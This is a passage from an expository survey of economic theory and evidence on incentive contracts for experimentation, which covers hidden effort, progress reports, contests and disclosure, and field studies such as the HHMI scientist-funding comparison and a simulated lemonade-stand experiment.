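Li says less about findings that are encouraging but not conclusive. After such a finding, the agent can still become more pessimistic, so he can again gain by skipping trials, perhaps while also hiding the finding. The principal must also decide how long to keep paying after each report. Posted bonuses remain optimal in some cases and are nearly optimal when a finding is almost conclusive.

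Findings that prove the project bad can be much easier to deal with. Suppose a trial costs 0.4 and succeeds with probability 0.2 on a good project and 0.1 on a bad one, and a trial of a bad project reveals that it is bad 30 per cent of the time. Success is worth 3, so a bad project isn't worth working on. If the project is initially equally likely to be good or bad, a trial without news raises the probability that it is good to 0.56. The principal can offer 2.67 for success on the first trial and 2.57 on the second, which just covers the agent's effort. If the agent learns that the project is bad, he would need 4 to continue, so he stops of his own accord. An agent who skips a trial misses only encouraging news, so he gains nothing by skipping. The principal gets the efficient amount of work and keeps the whole surplus.

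This changes if even a bad project is worth continuing. To keep an agent working after bad news, the principal has to offer him a higher bonus, and an agent who has received no news may then claim bad news to get it. Without discounting, she stops the project after bad news if the prize is below a certain threshold. If the prize is above the threshold, she offers every agent the higher bonus until he succeeds.

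### When progress reports are useful

Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, find that the principal should ask for reports even though she can't check them. They cite a 2006 survey in which 86 per cent of software practitioners had encountered false reports, most often about estimates and project status.

The project needs two breakthroughs, and only the agent sees the first. The principal and the agent both know from the start that the project can succeed, so the efficient plan is to continue until it does. As in Bergemann and Hege's model, the agent can keep the principal's money instead of working.

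A contract with a single deadline fails near the end. Suppose a project needs two breakthroughs, and an agent who works makes one a year on average. If he has made neither with two months left, he has a 1.2 per cent chance of finishing in time. With one month left, the chance is 0.3 per cent. It has fallen by almost three quarters, while the money he can divert has fallen by half, so at some point he stops working and keeps the money. The principal can't just dismiss agents who report no progress, because they would then claim to have made some.

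Green and Taylor's best contract guarantees funding up to a soft deadline, when the principal asks whether the agent has made the first breakthrough. If he says yes, he gets a fixed period to finish. If he says no, he goes on probation, and the principal may end the project at random, at a constant rate. If he reports a breakthrough during probation, he gets the same fixed period to finish.

The principal chooses the rate so that an agent who makes no progress can expect probation to last as long as the fixed period. Suppose the fixed period is six months. An agent without a breakthrough can divert money for six months if he lies, and for six months on average if he tells the truth, so he gains nothing by lying. An agent who has made the breakthrough prefers to report it, because he has a 39 per cent chance of finishing in six guaranteed months, compared with 33 per cent if he says nothing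 and stays on probation.

Probation also gives the project a better chance than a second fixed deadline. An agent who still needs both breakthroughs has a 9 per cent chance of making them within a fixed six months. On probation his chance is 13 per cent, because he gets a fresh six months if he makes the first one in time. Green and Taylor know of no funder that openly ends projects at random, but they see a similarity to the vague penalties that some agencies threaten for late reports.

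Reports matter here because the agent benefits from the funding itself. Ending the project punishes him even if he would never have earned a bonus, so the principal can threaten to end it to make him tell the truth. In Li's model, by contrast, an idle agent earns nothing, and ending the project takes away only the bonuses he might still have won. If Green and Taylor's agent supplied effort and had no money to divert, a bonus that covered his effort would be enough for the principal to reach the efficient outcome without reports.

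### When the truth comes out later

A company about to sell a new drug may hire scientists to find out whether the drug has a dangerous side effect. The company sees neither the tests nor their results, but everyone will learn the answer once enough patients have taken the drug. Gerardi and Maestri (2012) show in *A principal–agent model of sequential testing* that the principal should pay the agent only if his report turns out to be correct.

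Suppose the side effect exists with probability 0.5. Each test costs the agent 0.4 in effort and has a one-in-five chance of proving the side effect if it exists. For a contract with up to five tests and no discounting, Gerardi and Maestri's formula gives a payment of 6.88 for correctly reporting the side effect. The five-trial contract for effort described earlier had the same bonus and gave the agent a rent of 0.64.

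But an agent offered only this payment could skip the tests and announce a side effect immediately. He would be right half the time and earn 3.44 on average. The principal therefore also pays him 5.60 if he reports no proof after five tests and the drug turns out to be safe. This makes honest testing just as attractive as guessing, but it raises his rent to 3.44. The learning rent still accounts for 0.64 of this, and the principal pays the other 2.80 because only the agent sees the test results.

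More sensitive tests can make the rent smaller or larger. If each test detects an existing side effect only 5 per cent of the time, the rent is 8.91, because testing is so unproductive that the agent is strongly tempted to guess. At 50 per cent, the rent is 6.80, because the agent's belief falls quickly after each negative test and the learning rent is large. The rent also rises with the number of tests, so the principal again stops too early.

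Much of this rent exists because the principal can't fine the agent for a wrong answer. If she could fine him 6.88 for reporting a side effect that didn't exist, a guess would earn him nothing on average. She could then drop the payment of 5.60, and his rent would fall back to 0.64.

In *Buying Opinions*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) study an agent who chooses what kind of information to collect and how much. If he doesn't mind risk and the penalties for wrong reports can be large enough, the principal can get any information she wants for no more than it costs him to collect, plus what he could earn elsewhere. This holds even if he can walk away after learning the answer, but it fails if he dislikes risk. With limited liability and two possible states, the result holds only if she doesn't ask him to learn too much, given the cost of information and his outside option.

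In both of these models, the principal can check the report against the truth. Li's principal, by contrast, never observes the project's quality directly, and a success doesn't prove that the project was good. She therefore can't punish a false report afterward, but she can see successes and pay for them. Gerardi and Maestri's principal sees no successes, so she has to rely on what the agent tells her.

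### Paying for statistical evidence

A drug regulator may have no public success to reward and no time to wait to learn whether a drug works, but it can require the company to produce data that both can see. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, study contracts based on such data for agents who may know whether their product works. The agent pays an entry cost, such as the cost of setting up a trial, and receives a reward that depends on the data. He can look at the results after every observation and decide whether to stop.

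The principal wants to deter agents whose product has no effect. Applying an ordinary significance test after every patient would not deter them, because an agent with a useless drug could continue until he had a lucky run. Chugg and colleagues instead base the reward on an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is never negative. If the product has no effect, the average value of the e-process when the agent stops is at most 1, whatever rule he uses to decide when to stop. The e-process behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and can place only fair or unfavourable bets.

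Suppose half of patients recover without treatment. The evidence starts at 1, and the principal multiplies it by 1.4 for each patient who recovers and by 0.6 for each who doesn't. The average multiplier is 1 for a useless drug and 1.16 for a drug that raises the recovery rate to 70 per cent, so the evidence for the better drug averages 4.41 after ten patients. If the principal pays the entry cost multiplied by the final evidence, the maker of a useless drug can expect at most to get his money back. Chugg and colleagues prove that when the agent is paid only at the end, a contract deters all such agents if and only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process.

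A regulator may also want to grant partial approval while the trial is still running. It can't easily take back what the company has already earned, so the reward must not fall when later results are disappointing. The regulator can do this by making a payment the first time the evidence reaches a given level. If the drug is useless, the chance that the evidence ever reaches a level *a* is at most 1/*a*, so a payment of *r* at that level costs the regulator at most *r*/*a* on average.

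| Evidence level | Payment under a plan that favours early evidence | Payment under a plan that favours strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 6.40 |
| Most that a useless drug can earn on average | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With an entry cost of 1, both plans deter the maker of a useless drug. The principal doesn't need to know how likely the drug is to work or how patient the company is.

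The guarantee depends on genuine data, and it covers what the agent knows about his product but not how hard he works. The agent in this model also pays nothing for further observations after entering, whereas each additional patient in a real trial costs money.

The contract may deter some agents whose product works. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate only from 50 to 52 per cent, and the company values a payment 4 per cent less for each further patient it must wait for. If interim payments are based on this kind of evidence, Chugg and colleagues' bound implies that the company can't expect to earn more than its entry cost, so it has no reason to run the trial.

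## Several agents, and what the principal tells them

When several agents share a project, each can benefit from a success without working for it. *Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) studies a team whose members bear the burden of their own effort, cannot see one another's, and all gain equally from the first success. The members work too little and too late. Their effort declines over time but never stops completely until the project succeeds.

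### Two partners who wait for each other

Suppose two partners work on the project from the running example and split the prize, so a success is worth 10 to each. Time is continuous, as in the earlier funding examples. One partner working full time on a good project succeeds at an average rate of 0.2 a year, at a cost of 0.4 a year. Both partners discount at 5 per cent.

Sharing the prize makes each partner give up too soon. With only 10 to gain, he stops working when his belief falls to 2/10, or 0.2, while the efficient stopping belief is 0.1.

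Even when his belief is above 0.2, he may prefer to wait. At a belief of 0.25, a year of full-time work brings him 0.5 on average and costs 0.4, for a net gain of 0.1. If he postpones the work, he loses interest on that gain, or 0.005 a year. But if his colleague succeeds in the meantime, he saves the 0.4. A colleague who works at a fraction *u* of full time succeeds at a rate of 0.05*u* a year, so waiting saves 0.02*u* a year on average. The two amounts are equal when *u* is 0.25, and waiting would be better if the colleague worked more than that. In equilibrium, therefore, both work a quarter of the time.

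In general, with *B* for each partner's gain from a success, each works at the fraction

*u* = (*r*/λ)(*B*/*c* − 1/*a*),

or full time if this is more than 1.

| Belief | Effort of each partner | Years without success before reaching this belief | The same if both worked full time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 63% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.30 | 42% | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 5.5 | 2.7 |
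| 0.20 | 0% | never | 3.5 |

The efficient plan is for both partners to work full time for 5.5 years, until the belief reaches 0.1. Each would expect to gain 2.70 under this plan, compared with 2.41 in equilibrium.

Bonatti and Hörner find that larger teams take longer to succeed. At a belief of 0.25, the two partners together do half of one person's full-time work. If a third joined and each still stood to gain 10, the total would fall to three eighths.

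Better monitoring may not help, because a partner who sees the other shirking does more of the work later, as in the earlier comparison of hidden and visible effort. If the partners could see each other's effort, each would start at 20 per cent of full time instead of 75, and expect to gain only 1.61.

A deadline helps because it limits how long the partners can wait for each other. In the example, 3.08 years is the longest deadline that keeps both working full time. They reach a belief of 0.23 by then, which would otherwise take them more than seven years. But they abandon the project at that point, so each partner's expected gain rises only from 2.41 to 2.43.

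Deadlines can also affect what partners tell each other. *Delay and Deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014) models a joint project in which each partner knows privately whether his own part has succeeded. Unsuccessful partners free-ride while the deadline is far away. When it is close, successful partners stop revealing their success so that the others keep working.

Another remedy is to give more of the prize to whoever succeeds. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023) shows that payments between the winner and the losers can restore efficient effort even if nobody can observe it. In the running example, if the partners agreed that whoever succeeds keeps the whole 20, each would work full time until the belief reached 0.1.

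### Whether to announce a success in a contest

Halac, Kartik and Liu (2015), in *Contests for Experimentation*, find that a principal running a contest can sometimes do better by sharing the prize and keeping successes secret until the end than by giving the whole prize to the first agent to succeed. In their model, several equally able agents work on the same uncertain project for a fixed prize. The principal sees every success, but each agent sees only his own. The principal gains nothing from a second success.

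Suppose two agents can each run up to two trials of the project in the running example, at an effort cost of 0.4 per trial. The table shows the smallest prize that makes both willing to run a second trial if they haven't succeeded.

| | Principal announces a first-trial success | Principal keeps it secret |
|---|---|---|
| First to succeed takes the prize | 5.69 | 6.25 |
| All who succeed share the prize | 5.69 | 5.49 |

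If the principal announces successes and the winner takes all, an agent who hears nothing after the first trial knows that both agents have failed. His belief falls to 0.39, lower than the 0.44 he would reach from his own failure alone. If he succeeds on the second trial, he expects to receive 90 per cent of the prize, because there is a 20 per cent chance that the other agent succeeds too and they split it. A second trial is therefore worthwhile for him only if the prize *w* satisfies 0.39 × 0.2 × 0.9*w* ≥ 0.4.

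Secrecy alone makes matters worse. An agent who has failed sees a 9 per cent chance that the other has already succeeded, in which case the prize is gone. He can earn something only if both have failed, and in that case his belief is still 0.39.

Sharing alone doesn't help either. It gives an agent a reason to work after the other has succeeded, but by then the principal no longer needs it. If both have failed, his incentive to work is the same as before.

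When the principal combines the two, the 9 per cent chance becomes valuable to the agent. If the other agent has succeeded, the project must be good, and he can still win half the prize. With a prize of 5.49, a second trial is then worth 0.55 on average, more than its cost. This prospect keeps him working when neither has succeeded, which is the case the principal cares about.

In this two-trial example, hidden sharing makes a difference only if the prize is between 5.49 and 5.69. With a larger prize, the public contest also gets both agents to run a second trial, and with a smaller one neither contest does. The comparison is simpler when time runs continuously and the agents can work for as long as they like. Halac and colleagues find that, with two agents, hidden sharing then produces a success more often than the public contest if and only if

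λ × *w*/2 > cost of a year's work.

Here λ is again the rate of success on a good project, 0.2 a year in the running example, where a year's work costs 0.4. The condition means that an agent who knew his rival had succeeded would still want to work for half the prize, so the prize has to be more than 4. If everyone knew from the start that the project was good, secrecy would have no advantage, because the agents would learn nothing from failures.

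With a prize of 10, the agents in a public winner-takes-all contest stop after 3.5 years, when their common belief reaches 2/10. By then a good project has succeeded 75 per cent of the time. In a hidden sharing contest, each agent works for 4.6 years. At that point his belief is 0.286 and he expects to keep 70 per cent of the prize if he succeeds, so the expected reward per unit of success probability is 0.286 × 0.7 × 10 = 2, which equals its cost. A good project succeeds 84 per cent of the time in this contest.

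The public contest does better when the project is promising but the prize is small. With a starting belief of 0.9 and a prize of 3, half the prize is less than the cost of producing a success. The public contest then produces a success in 78 per cent of good projects, compared with 66 per cent for the hidden contest.

### What secrecy wastes

In a hidden contest, an agent may go on working after his rival has succeeded. A principal with a fixed prize budget may not mind, but the wasted effort reduces the social surplus. If a success is worth 20 and the prize is 10, the surplus is 5.37 in the hidden contest and 5.36 in the public one, because the extra effort almost exactly offsets the benefit of more frequent success. If a success is worth 40 and the prize is still 10, the surplus is 13.77 in the hidden contest and 12.86 in the public one. Secrecy is therefore most useful when the prize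 budget is far below the value of the discovery, as it may be for a medical advance. If the principal could offer a prize equal to the full value, the public winner-takes-all contest would be efficient without secrecy.

Agents can experiment too much in other settings where outcomes are private. In a model by Dinah Rosenberg and colleagues, cited in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), agents cannot return to a project once they leave it, and in some equilibria they experiment more than is efficient.

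Adding agents to a public winner-takes-all contest does not change the chance of success, because they only reach the same stopping belief sooner. In a hidden sharing contest, more agents can raise the chance of success. With a prize of 10 in the running example, a good project succeeds 84 per cent of the time with two agents, 87 per cent with three and 88 per cent with five. But each additional agent reduces everyone's expected share, and in one of Halac and colleagues' examples the chance of success peaks at four agents.

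With more than two agents, the principal may do best to start with a public winner-takes-all contest and switch to a hidden contest with a shared prize if nobody has succeeded by a set date. As agents grow more pessimistic, secrecy becomes more useful, and sharing the prize does less harm because fewer successes are likely to follow. This design is best if the principal's only choice about disclosure is when to reveal the full record of successes. She can sometimes do better with other messages, such as telling agents whether more than a certain number of them have succeeded.

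The agents must also keep the secret. A contestant who has succeeded would like his rivals to stop, so that he doesn't have to share the prize. But if he tells them he has succeeded, they learn that the project is good as well as that they can win less. If an equal share among all the contestants is still enough to make each of them work, the news would make them work harder, so he has no reason to tell them. He may also be unable to prove his success without giving away the solution. In the Netflix contest, for instance, he would probably have had to show his rivals the algorithm.

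In *Optimal Feedback in Contests*, Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues let the principal choose when the contest ends as well as what to reveal. Their best contest runs in cycles of fixed length. At the end of each cycle, everyone who has succeeded shares the prize equally. If nobody has, the principal tells the agents so and starts another cycle.

### Copying a colleague's discovery

Agents can also free-ride without sharing a prize. If they pay for their own experiments and keep their own winnings but see everyone's results, each may wait for the others to find out whether a method works. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe this effect in the model of Keller and colleagues, where several people use copies of the same risky arm. In the symmetric equilibrium, they experiment no more in total than one person would alone, and more slowly. Taking turns can improve the result.

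*Incentives for Parallel Innovation* (Ederer, 2021) adds a second agent to Manso's two-period choice between a familiar method and a new one. Suppose the familiar method succeeds 42 per cent of the time. The agents at first expect a new method to succeed 30 per cent of the time, but after one success they expect 70 per cent. All methods take the same effort, and both agents see the first results before choosing again.

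If both agents use the familiar method throughout, they produce 1.68 successes on average. If one tries the new method first and both adopt it when it works, they produce 1.73, which is the best they can do. But the agent who tries it lowers his own expected successes from 0.84 to 0.80, while raising his colleague's from 0.84 to 0.92. If each earns a bonus only for his own successes, neither will try the new method.

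Dividing the output equally would make each agent care about the other's gain. But it would also give an idle agent half of what the other produced, so a principal who cannot see effort needs a more selective contract. Ederer's contract pays the explorer nothing for an early success, because such a payment would only encourage him to use the familiar method. If he succeeds and both agents adopt his method, each receives a bonus only when both succeed in the second period.

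Joint success is useful evidence of the follower's effort in the second period because both agents are then using the same method. Suppose each agent's effort cost is 1 per period of work, and an idle agent succeeds 25 per cent of the time. To make the follower work in the second period, the principal could pay him 2.22 whenever he succeeds, at an average cost of 1.56, or 2.78 only when both agents succeed, at an average cost of 1.49. One agent's success in that period makes it more likely that the method is good, so two agents who use it succeed together 54 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent if their results were independent.

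The explorer's bonus for joint success is much larger, at 10.40, because it must also give him a reason to try the new method. He now benefits when his colleague succeeds with the method the explorer discovered. If the new method fails, both agents return to the familiar one and the principal pays each for his own successes. She is less likely to reward an early failure than in Manso's model, because the colleague's results provide more evidence about what the explorer did.

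When the principal wants both agents to try different new methods, each may be tempted to idle and then copy the other. If only one succeeds, she again rewards later joint success, with more for the discoverer. If both succeed, each should continue with his own method. She may then pay an agent more when his colleague fails in the second period, because an agent who had copied his colleague's method would be more likely to succeed or fail along with him. The best contract can therefore combine team pay after one success with competition after two. Ederer notes that the argument applies more to small groups than to company-wide profit sharing, where one worker has little effect on the total.

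### Keeping an agent's own success from him

A principal may also hide information when she has only one agent. *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2025) studies a principal who designs an agent's pay and feedback together. Only she sees whether he has succeeded. In the main application, the agent is a young associate at a professional firm, and he succeeds when the firm sees proof that he could become a partner. The firm also values the hours he works.

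This differs from the running example, where work after the first success is worthless, so a principal with one agent would want him to stop. Here the firm still profits from the associate's work after it has the proof. But once he knows he has succeeded, he has nothing more to gain and stops working. The firm can commit to its promises, so it cannot deny a success to avoid paying for it.

Suppose a year of the associate's work is worth 1 to the firm and costs him 0.25. He is equally likely to be suited to partnership or not. If he is suited, his work produces the proof at an average rate of 0.5 a year, and otherwise it never does. There is no discounting. The next table compares the best contracts under three feedback policies.

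| Feedback | Longest time he may work | Average time worked | Average reward | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.07 years | 2.32 years | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| None until the end | 2.77 years | 2.77 years | 1.50 | 1.27 |
| None for 2.20 years, then immediate | 3.07 years | 2.75 years | 1.44 | 1.31 |

The last policy is the best possible one. During the first 2.20 years, the associate hears nothing and keeps working whether or not he has succeeded. The firm then tells him whether it has the proof, which it does a third of the time. If it doesn't, he continues until he succeeds or reaches the final date, and the firm tells him about a success at once. He earns 3.82 for a success in the silent phase and 2.82 for a later one.

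A firm that doesn't tell an associate whether he has succeeded has to pay him more, because he may be working for nothing. In return, the firm gets work from people who would otherwise have stopped.

The silence comes first because a higher reward late in the contract would force the firm to raise all the earlier rewards too. Otherwise, the associate could pause and try for the larger reward later. Ely and colleagues call this effect backward compounding, and the firm avoids it by ending the silence early. In Bergemann and Hege's model, each additional trial raised the agent's earlier rewards for a similar reason.

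In this example, the silent phase lasts for

ln((1 − *k*)/*k*)/λ

years, where *k* is the associate's cost per year of work, measured as a share of its value to the firm, and λ is the rate at which a suitable associate produces the proof. At a cost of 0.4 the phase shrinks from 2.20 years to 0.81, and at 0.5 or more it disappears. The starting belief affects the final date but not the length of the silence. If the proof also has a value of its own to the firm, the firm extends the transparent phase and leaves the silent phase unchanged.

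Sometimes the associate can tell that he has succeeded. If he notices half of his successes immediately, the silent phase still lasts 2.20 years. The extra reward for succeeding during this phase falls from 1.00 to 0.50, because he is less likely to keep working after a success he hasn't noticed. But the firm gets less work from him, and its profit falls.

Ely and colleagues cite David Maister's 1993 study of professional firms, which found that partners often withhold information about performance from associates to prolong their trial period. Maister advised against the practice because it can discourage strong performers. In Ely and colleagues' model, the higher reward reflects a version of this problem, and some silence is still profitable. But they assume that the associate works at full strength as long as the reward is adequate and can't leave for a firm that would tell him sooner.

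With several agents and a fixed prize, Ely and colleagues find that the principal should again stay silent at first and then become transparent. An agent who succeeds in the silent phase receives a larger share of the prize than one who succeeds later.

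## What experiments and field data show

Most of the evidence on these contracts concerns one prediction, that people try more new methods when the penalty for early failure is small. There is much less evidence on the learning rent, or on whether principals stop projects too soon.

### A lemonade stand with a better location

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested Manso's theory by having people run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. Each period, subjects chose the stand's location and the lemonade's price, colour, sugar content and lemon content. A letter from the previous manager, who had never tried another location, recommended selling sour green lemonade at a high price in the business district. The most profitable plan was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade by the school, but moving there raised profit only if the subject also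 changed at least two other choices.

Ederer and Manso randomly assigned subjects to different contracts. One group received a fixed wage of 50 francs (50 cents) per period. Another received half of all profits. A third received half of the profits from the last ten periods only, so failures in the first ten did not reduce their pay.

Two more groups had this third contract with a threat of dismissal. The experiment ended after ten periods for any participant who had earned less than 800 francs in profit. In one of these groups, dismissed participants received 250 francs in severance pay.

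| Pay | Subjects | Choices of a new location in the first ten periods | Subjects at the best location in the final period | Highest profit in any period, on average (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% | 128 |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% | 117 |
| Half of profits from the last ten periods | 47 | 82% | 80% | 145 |
| The same, with dismissal | 71 | 47% | 45% | 126 |
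| The same, with dismissal and severance pay | 78 | 59% | 65% | 134 |

Paying subjects only for profits from later periods, rather than for all profits, doubled the share who ended at the best location. It also raised the average profit per period from 96 to 111 francs, although these subjects were paid less. The fixed-wage group's average profit was 102 francs.

Subjects paid only for late profits spent more time on their decisions than the fixed-wage group even in the first ten periods, which didn't affect their pay. Standard models of repeated effort predict that people will idle in such periods. The fixed-wage subjects also explored, but less systematically. Of these subjects, 55 per cent kept careful records of their choices and profits, compared with 82 per cent of those paid for late profits.

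The threat of dismissal removed most of the benefit of late pay. A subject could reach the 800-franc threshold for keeping his job by following the old manager's plan, while exploring risked falling short. Ederer and Manso point out that this result depends on where they set the threshold.

The evidence for severance pay is weaker. Severance pay raised exploration in the first ten periods from 47 to 59 per cent of choices. But the final-period figures in the table leave out participants who had been dismissed, who were 18 per cent of the group without severance pay and 27 per cent of the group with it. When all participants are compared by their locations after ten periods, the advantage of severance pay is small enough to be due to chance.

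The contract may also have served as a hint, since people paid only for late profits might have guessed that exploring was a good idea. Ederer and Manso therefore showed another 70 people both contracts and had each roll a die to determine which one applied. Of those paid only for late profits, 69 per cent ended at the best location, compared with 39 per cent of those paid for all profits.

The experiment is good evidence that tolerance for early failure encourages exploration. It doesn't show how often exploration is worthwhile, because Ederer and Manso deliberately placed the best location somewhere new. It also can't measure a learning rent, since no principal had to adjust her offers as she grew more pessimistic about a project. Subjects couldn't end the project early, so the results don't show when people would give up.

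### When late pay rewards idleness

Ederer and Manso's second experiment allowed for cases where exploring was a bad idea. Thirty people played a two-period gold-prospecting game. In each period, a player could stay at home or search one of two mountains. The familiar mountain yielded 100 nuggets half the time. The new one yielded 100 nuggets every time if it was rich and nothing if it was poor. Searching cost 0.25 nuggets on the familiar mountain and 0.75 on the new one, while staying at home was free.

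Every player faced two contracts in turn. Under one, players kept 10 per cent of the gold from both periods, and under the other, 10 per cent from the second period only.

Suppose the new mountain is rich with probability 0.35. A player paid for both periods expects to earn 9.5 nuggets after costs by using the familiar mountain throughout, and 9.1 by trying the new one first. A player paid only for the second period does better by trying the new mountain first, which earns him 5.6 nuggets on average, compared with 4.75 for staying at home in the first period and then using the familiar mountain.

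| Chance that the new mountain is rich | Players who tried it first, paid for both periods | Players who tried it first, paid for the second | Players who stayed at home first, paid for the second | Principal's expected profit, paying for both periods | Principal's expected profit, paying for the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 2 | 17 | 75.5 | 59.5 |
| 35% | 9 | 24 | 1 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
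| 45% | 18 | 23 | 2 | 94.2 | 103.1 |

When the new mountain was unpromising, late pay led more than half of the players to idle in the first period, and the principal would have earned less. This supports the earlier warning that tolerating failure can also reward idleness. At a chance of 35 per cent, to get a risk-neutral player to explore, a principal who insisted on paying for both periods would have had to give him 27 per cent of the gold instead of 10 per cent.

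This game follows Manso's model closely, but only 30 people played it, and for small sums. The principal was hypothetical, so the game shows how agents respond to contracts but not which contracts principals would offer.

### Scientists on long grants

The best-known field study compares two ways of funding biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, appoints scientists for five years, gives them broad freedom to change direction and usually renews their appointments at least once. If it doesn't renew an appointment, it phases out the money over two years. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health last three to five years, have more specific aims and stop immediately if the agency doesn't renew them.

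Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared scientists funded in these two ways. According to MIT News, they tracked the work through 2006 of 73 life scientists whom HHMI had begun to support between 1993 and 1995. The main comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and held ordinary grants. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists before the appointments, and compared how the two groups' output changed.

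"Incentives and Creativity: Evidence from the Academic Life Sciences" estimates that an appointment by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) increased a scientist's number of papers by 39 per cent, and the number among the most cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. HHMI scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, adjusting for the papers' age. They also began to use new keywords, which suggests that they moved into new areas.

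Bolder research should produce more hits and more flops, and both rose. But the number of flops rose roughly in proportion to the number of papers, so a paper was no more likely to flop than before. The increase in flops may reflect higher output rather than greater risk. Higher output less easily explains the rise in highly cited papers, which was more than twice as large as the rise in output.

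Part of that rise may come from prestige. Grant's *The HHMI Bump* describes a later study of more than 3,600 papers that 424 HHMI scientists had published shortly before their appointments. These papers received 12 per cent more citations than expected, although the appointment could not have improved work already in print. Suppose that doubling a citation threshold cuts the number of papers that reach it to a quarter. A 12 per cent increase in citations would then put 25 per cent more papers above a fixed threshold. A prestige effect of this size would explain some, but not most, of the rise in highly cited papers.

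The comparison has two other weaknesses. HHMI's judges may have recognised promise that didn't yet show in a scientist's record, and weighting scientists by their past achievements cannot correct for that. HHMI also offers money, freedom and tolerance of failure together, so the study cannot show how much each contributes.

*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compares successful and unsuccessful applicants for a British award. The winners went on to receive much more research income, but the study found no significant difference in publications or citations between the two groups. This suggests that money alone may not explain the HHMI result. However, the study doesn't test tolerance for failure, because it only compares scientists who won the award with those who didn't.

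Azoulay and colleagues' results fit Manso's prediction that agents explore more when an early failure doesn't end their funding. The results don't show whether scientists on ordinary grants worked less hard, or whether the agency ended worthwhile projects. Paper counts also leave out experiments that never led to a paper.

### More patents, with two explanations

Bankruptcy law also determines how much entrepreneurs lose when they fail. A lenient law lets them keep some property and start again, while a strict one gives creditors more. *Incentives for Innovation*, by Ederer and Manso, reports a study by Acharya and Subramanian of countries that changed their laws. Those that strengthened creditors' rights produced 9.7 per cent fewer patents, and those that weakened them produced 10.7 per cent more. The fall was largest in the most innovative industries.

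These industries also borrowed relatively less after creditors gained power. They may have produced fewer patents because they had less money to spend, even if their managers were just as willing to take risks.

*Dead Ends* (Sadler 2017) cites several studies which found that companies produce more patents, or more heavily cited ones, when they give managers long-term incentives or severance pay, or have a culture that tolerates failure. These are correlations, and they may arise because innovative companies are more likely to choose such policies.

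Sadler also offers an explanation that doesn't depend on fear of failure. In his model, an agent works on one idea at a time and needs a while to think of the next. If success would bring him a large reward, he dislikes that delay and keeps working on an idea that has probably failed. A smaller reward can speed up innovation by making him move on sooner.

Weaker early incentives help in Manso's model because the agent becomes more willing to try a new idea, and in Sadler's because he becomes more willing to abandon one. Either change can lead to more patents, so researchers can't tell from a patent count whether agents were trying too few new ideas or trying each one too many times. They would need to know how long people spent on each idea before giving up.

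### Venture capital

Venture capitalists usually provide money in stages, and founders' shares shrink from one round to the next. Both patterns fit Bergemann and Hege's model, but they would probably occur even if investors could see everything a founder did.

Staging lets an investor stop funding a project once it looks bad. In the running example, a planner with no incentive problem would also fund one trial at a time, because an early success or a run of failures would make the remaining money unnecessary. Staged funding therefore shows that investors learn as they go, but not that they worry that agents will be idle.

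A decline in founders' ownership shares is also weak evidence for Bergemann and Hege's model, because any issue of new shares reduces those shares. The model concerns how a single contract divides the proceeds of an early success compared with a late one. To test it, researchers would need the contract terms, not just ownership records from after each round.

Mahdikhani (2025), in *Why Venture Later?*, looks for hidden effort one level higher, between venture capital firms and the institutions that invest in their funds. In the model, a firm raises two funds in succession and can use the first to learn about an unfamiliar industry. The institutions can't see whether the firm monitors its entrepreneurs properly. If this moral hazard is severe, the firm puts less of the first fund into the new industry and the institutions put less money into the second fund.

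Mahdikhani tests this with 1,790 pairs of first and second funds raised between 1995 and 2023. The main results cover the 516 firms whose second fund focused on a different industry from the first. Nobody can observe how hard these firms worked, so Mahdikhani treats the problem as severe if a firm raised its second fund within three years of the first. Such a firm has sold fewer of its companies and can more easily exaggerate what the rest are worth.

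The average firm invested about half of its first fund outside its main industry, and these firms invested 4 to 6 percentage points less. Their second funds were also 30 to 37 per cent smaller, relative to their first, than those of firms that waited longer.

The results match the model's predictions, but the link to hidden effort is weak. A short gap between funds is a measure of the opportunity to misreport values, but it may have other causes. For example, a firm with a good reputation can raise money quickly. A firm that returns to investors early also has fewer results to show them, which could explain a smaller second fund without any misconduct.

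Mahdikhani tries to isolate the effect of a short gap by using the total venture capital raised in the year after each first fund. But this total is the same for all first funds of a given year, and the calculations already control for the year, so it is unclear how the total could distinguish one firm from another. The paper also describes the total's effect inconsistently, first as making a quick second fund harder to raise and later as making it easier.

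The study is therefore suggestive evidence that conflicts between investors and fund managers reduce exploration, but it does not measure a learning rent. Lower investment in an unfamiliar industry also does not prove under-experimentation, because the firm may be right to invest less.

### Hidden effort and learning, tested separately

The theory combines hidden effort with learning from failure, and laboratory experiments have mostly tested them one at a time.

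In *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility*, Hoppe and Schmitz study hidden effort without learning by having subjects negotiate contracts for a single task. When effort was hidden, how much agents worked depended heavily on whether the contract could link pay to the outcome. If it could, most pairs agreed on terms that made working worthwhile. This supports the basic theory of moral hazard, but with only one task, agents could not postpone work to a later trial.

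Hudja and Woods (2024), in *Exploration versus exploitation*, study learning without hidden effort. Subjects chose between a safe option and a risky one of unknown quality, as in the single-person version of the model by Keller and colleagues, and kept their winnings. They explored more when the theory predicts more exploration, but they responded less than predicted to their starting belief and to the value of the safe option. They also typically explored less than the theory predicts.

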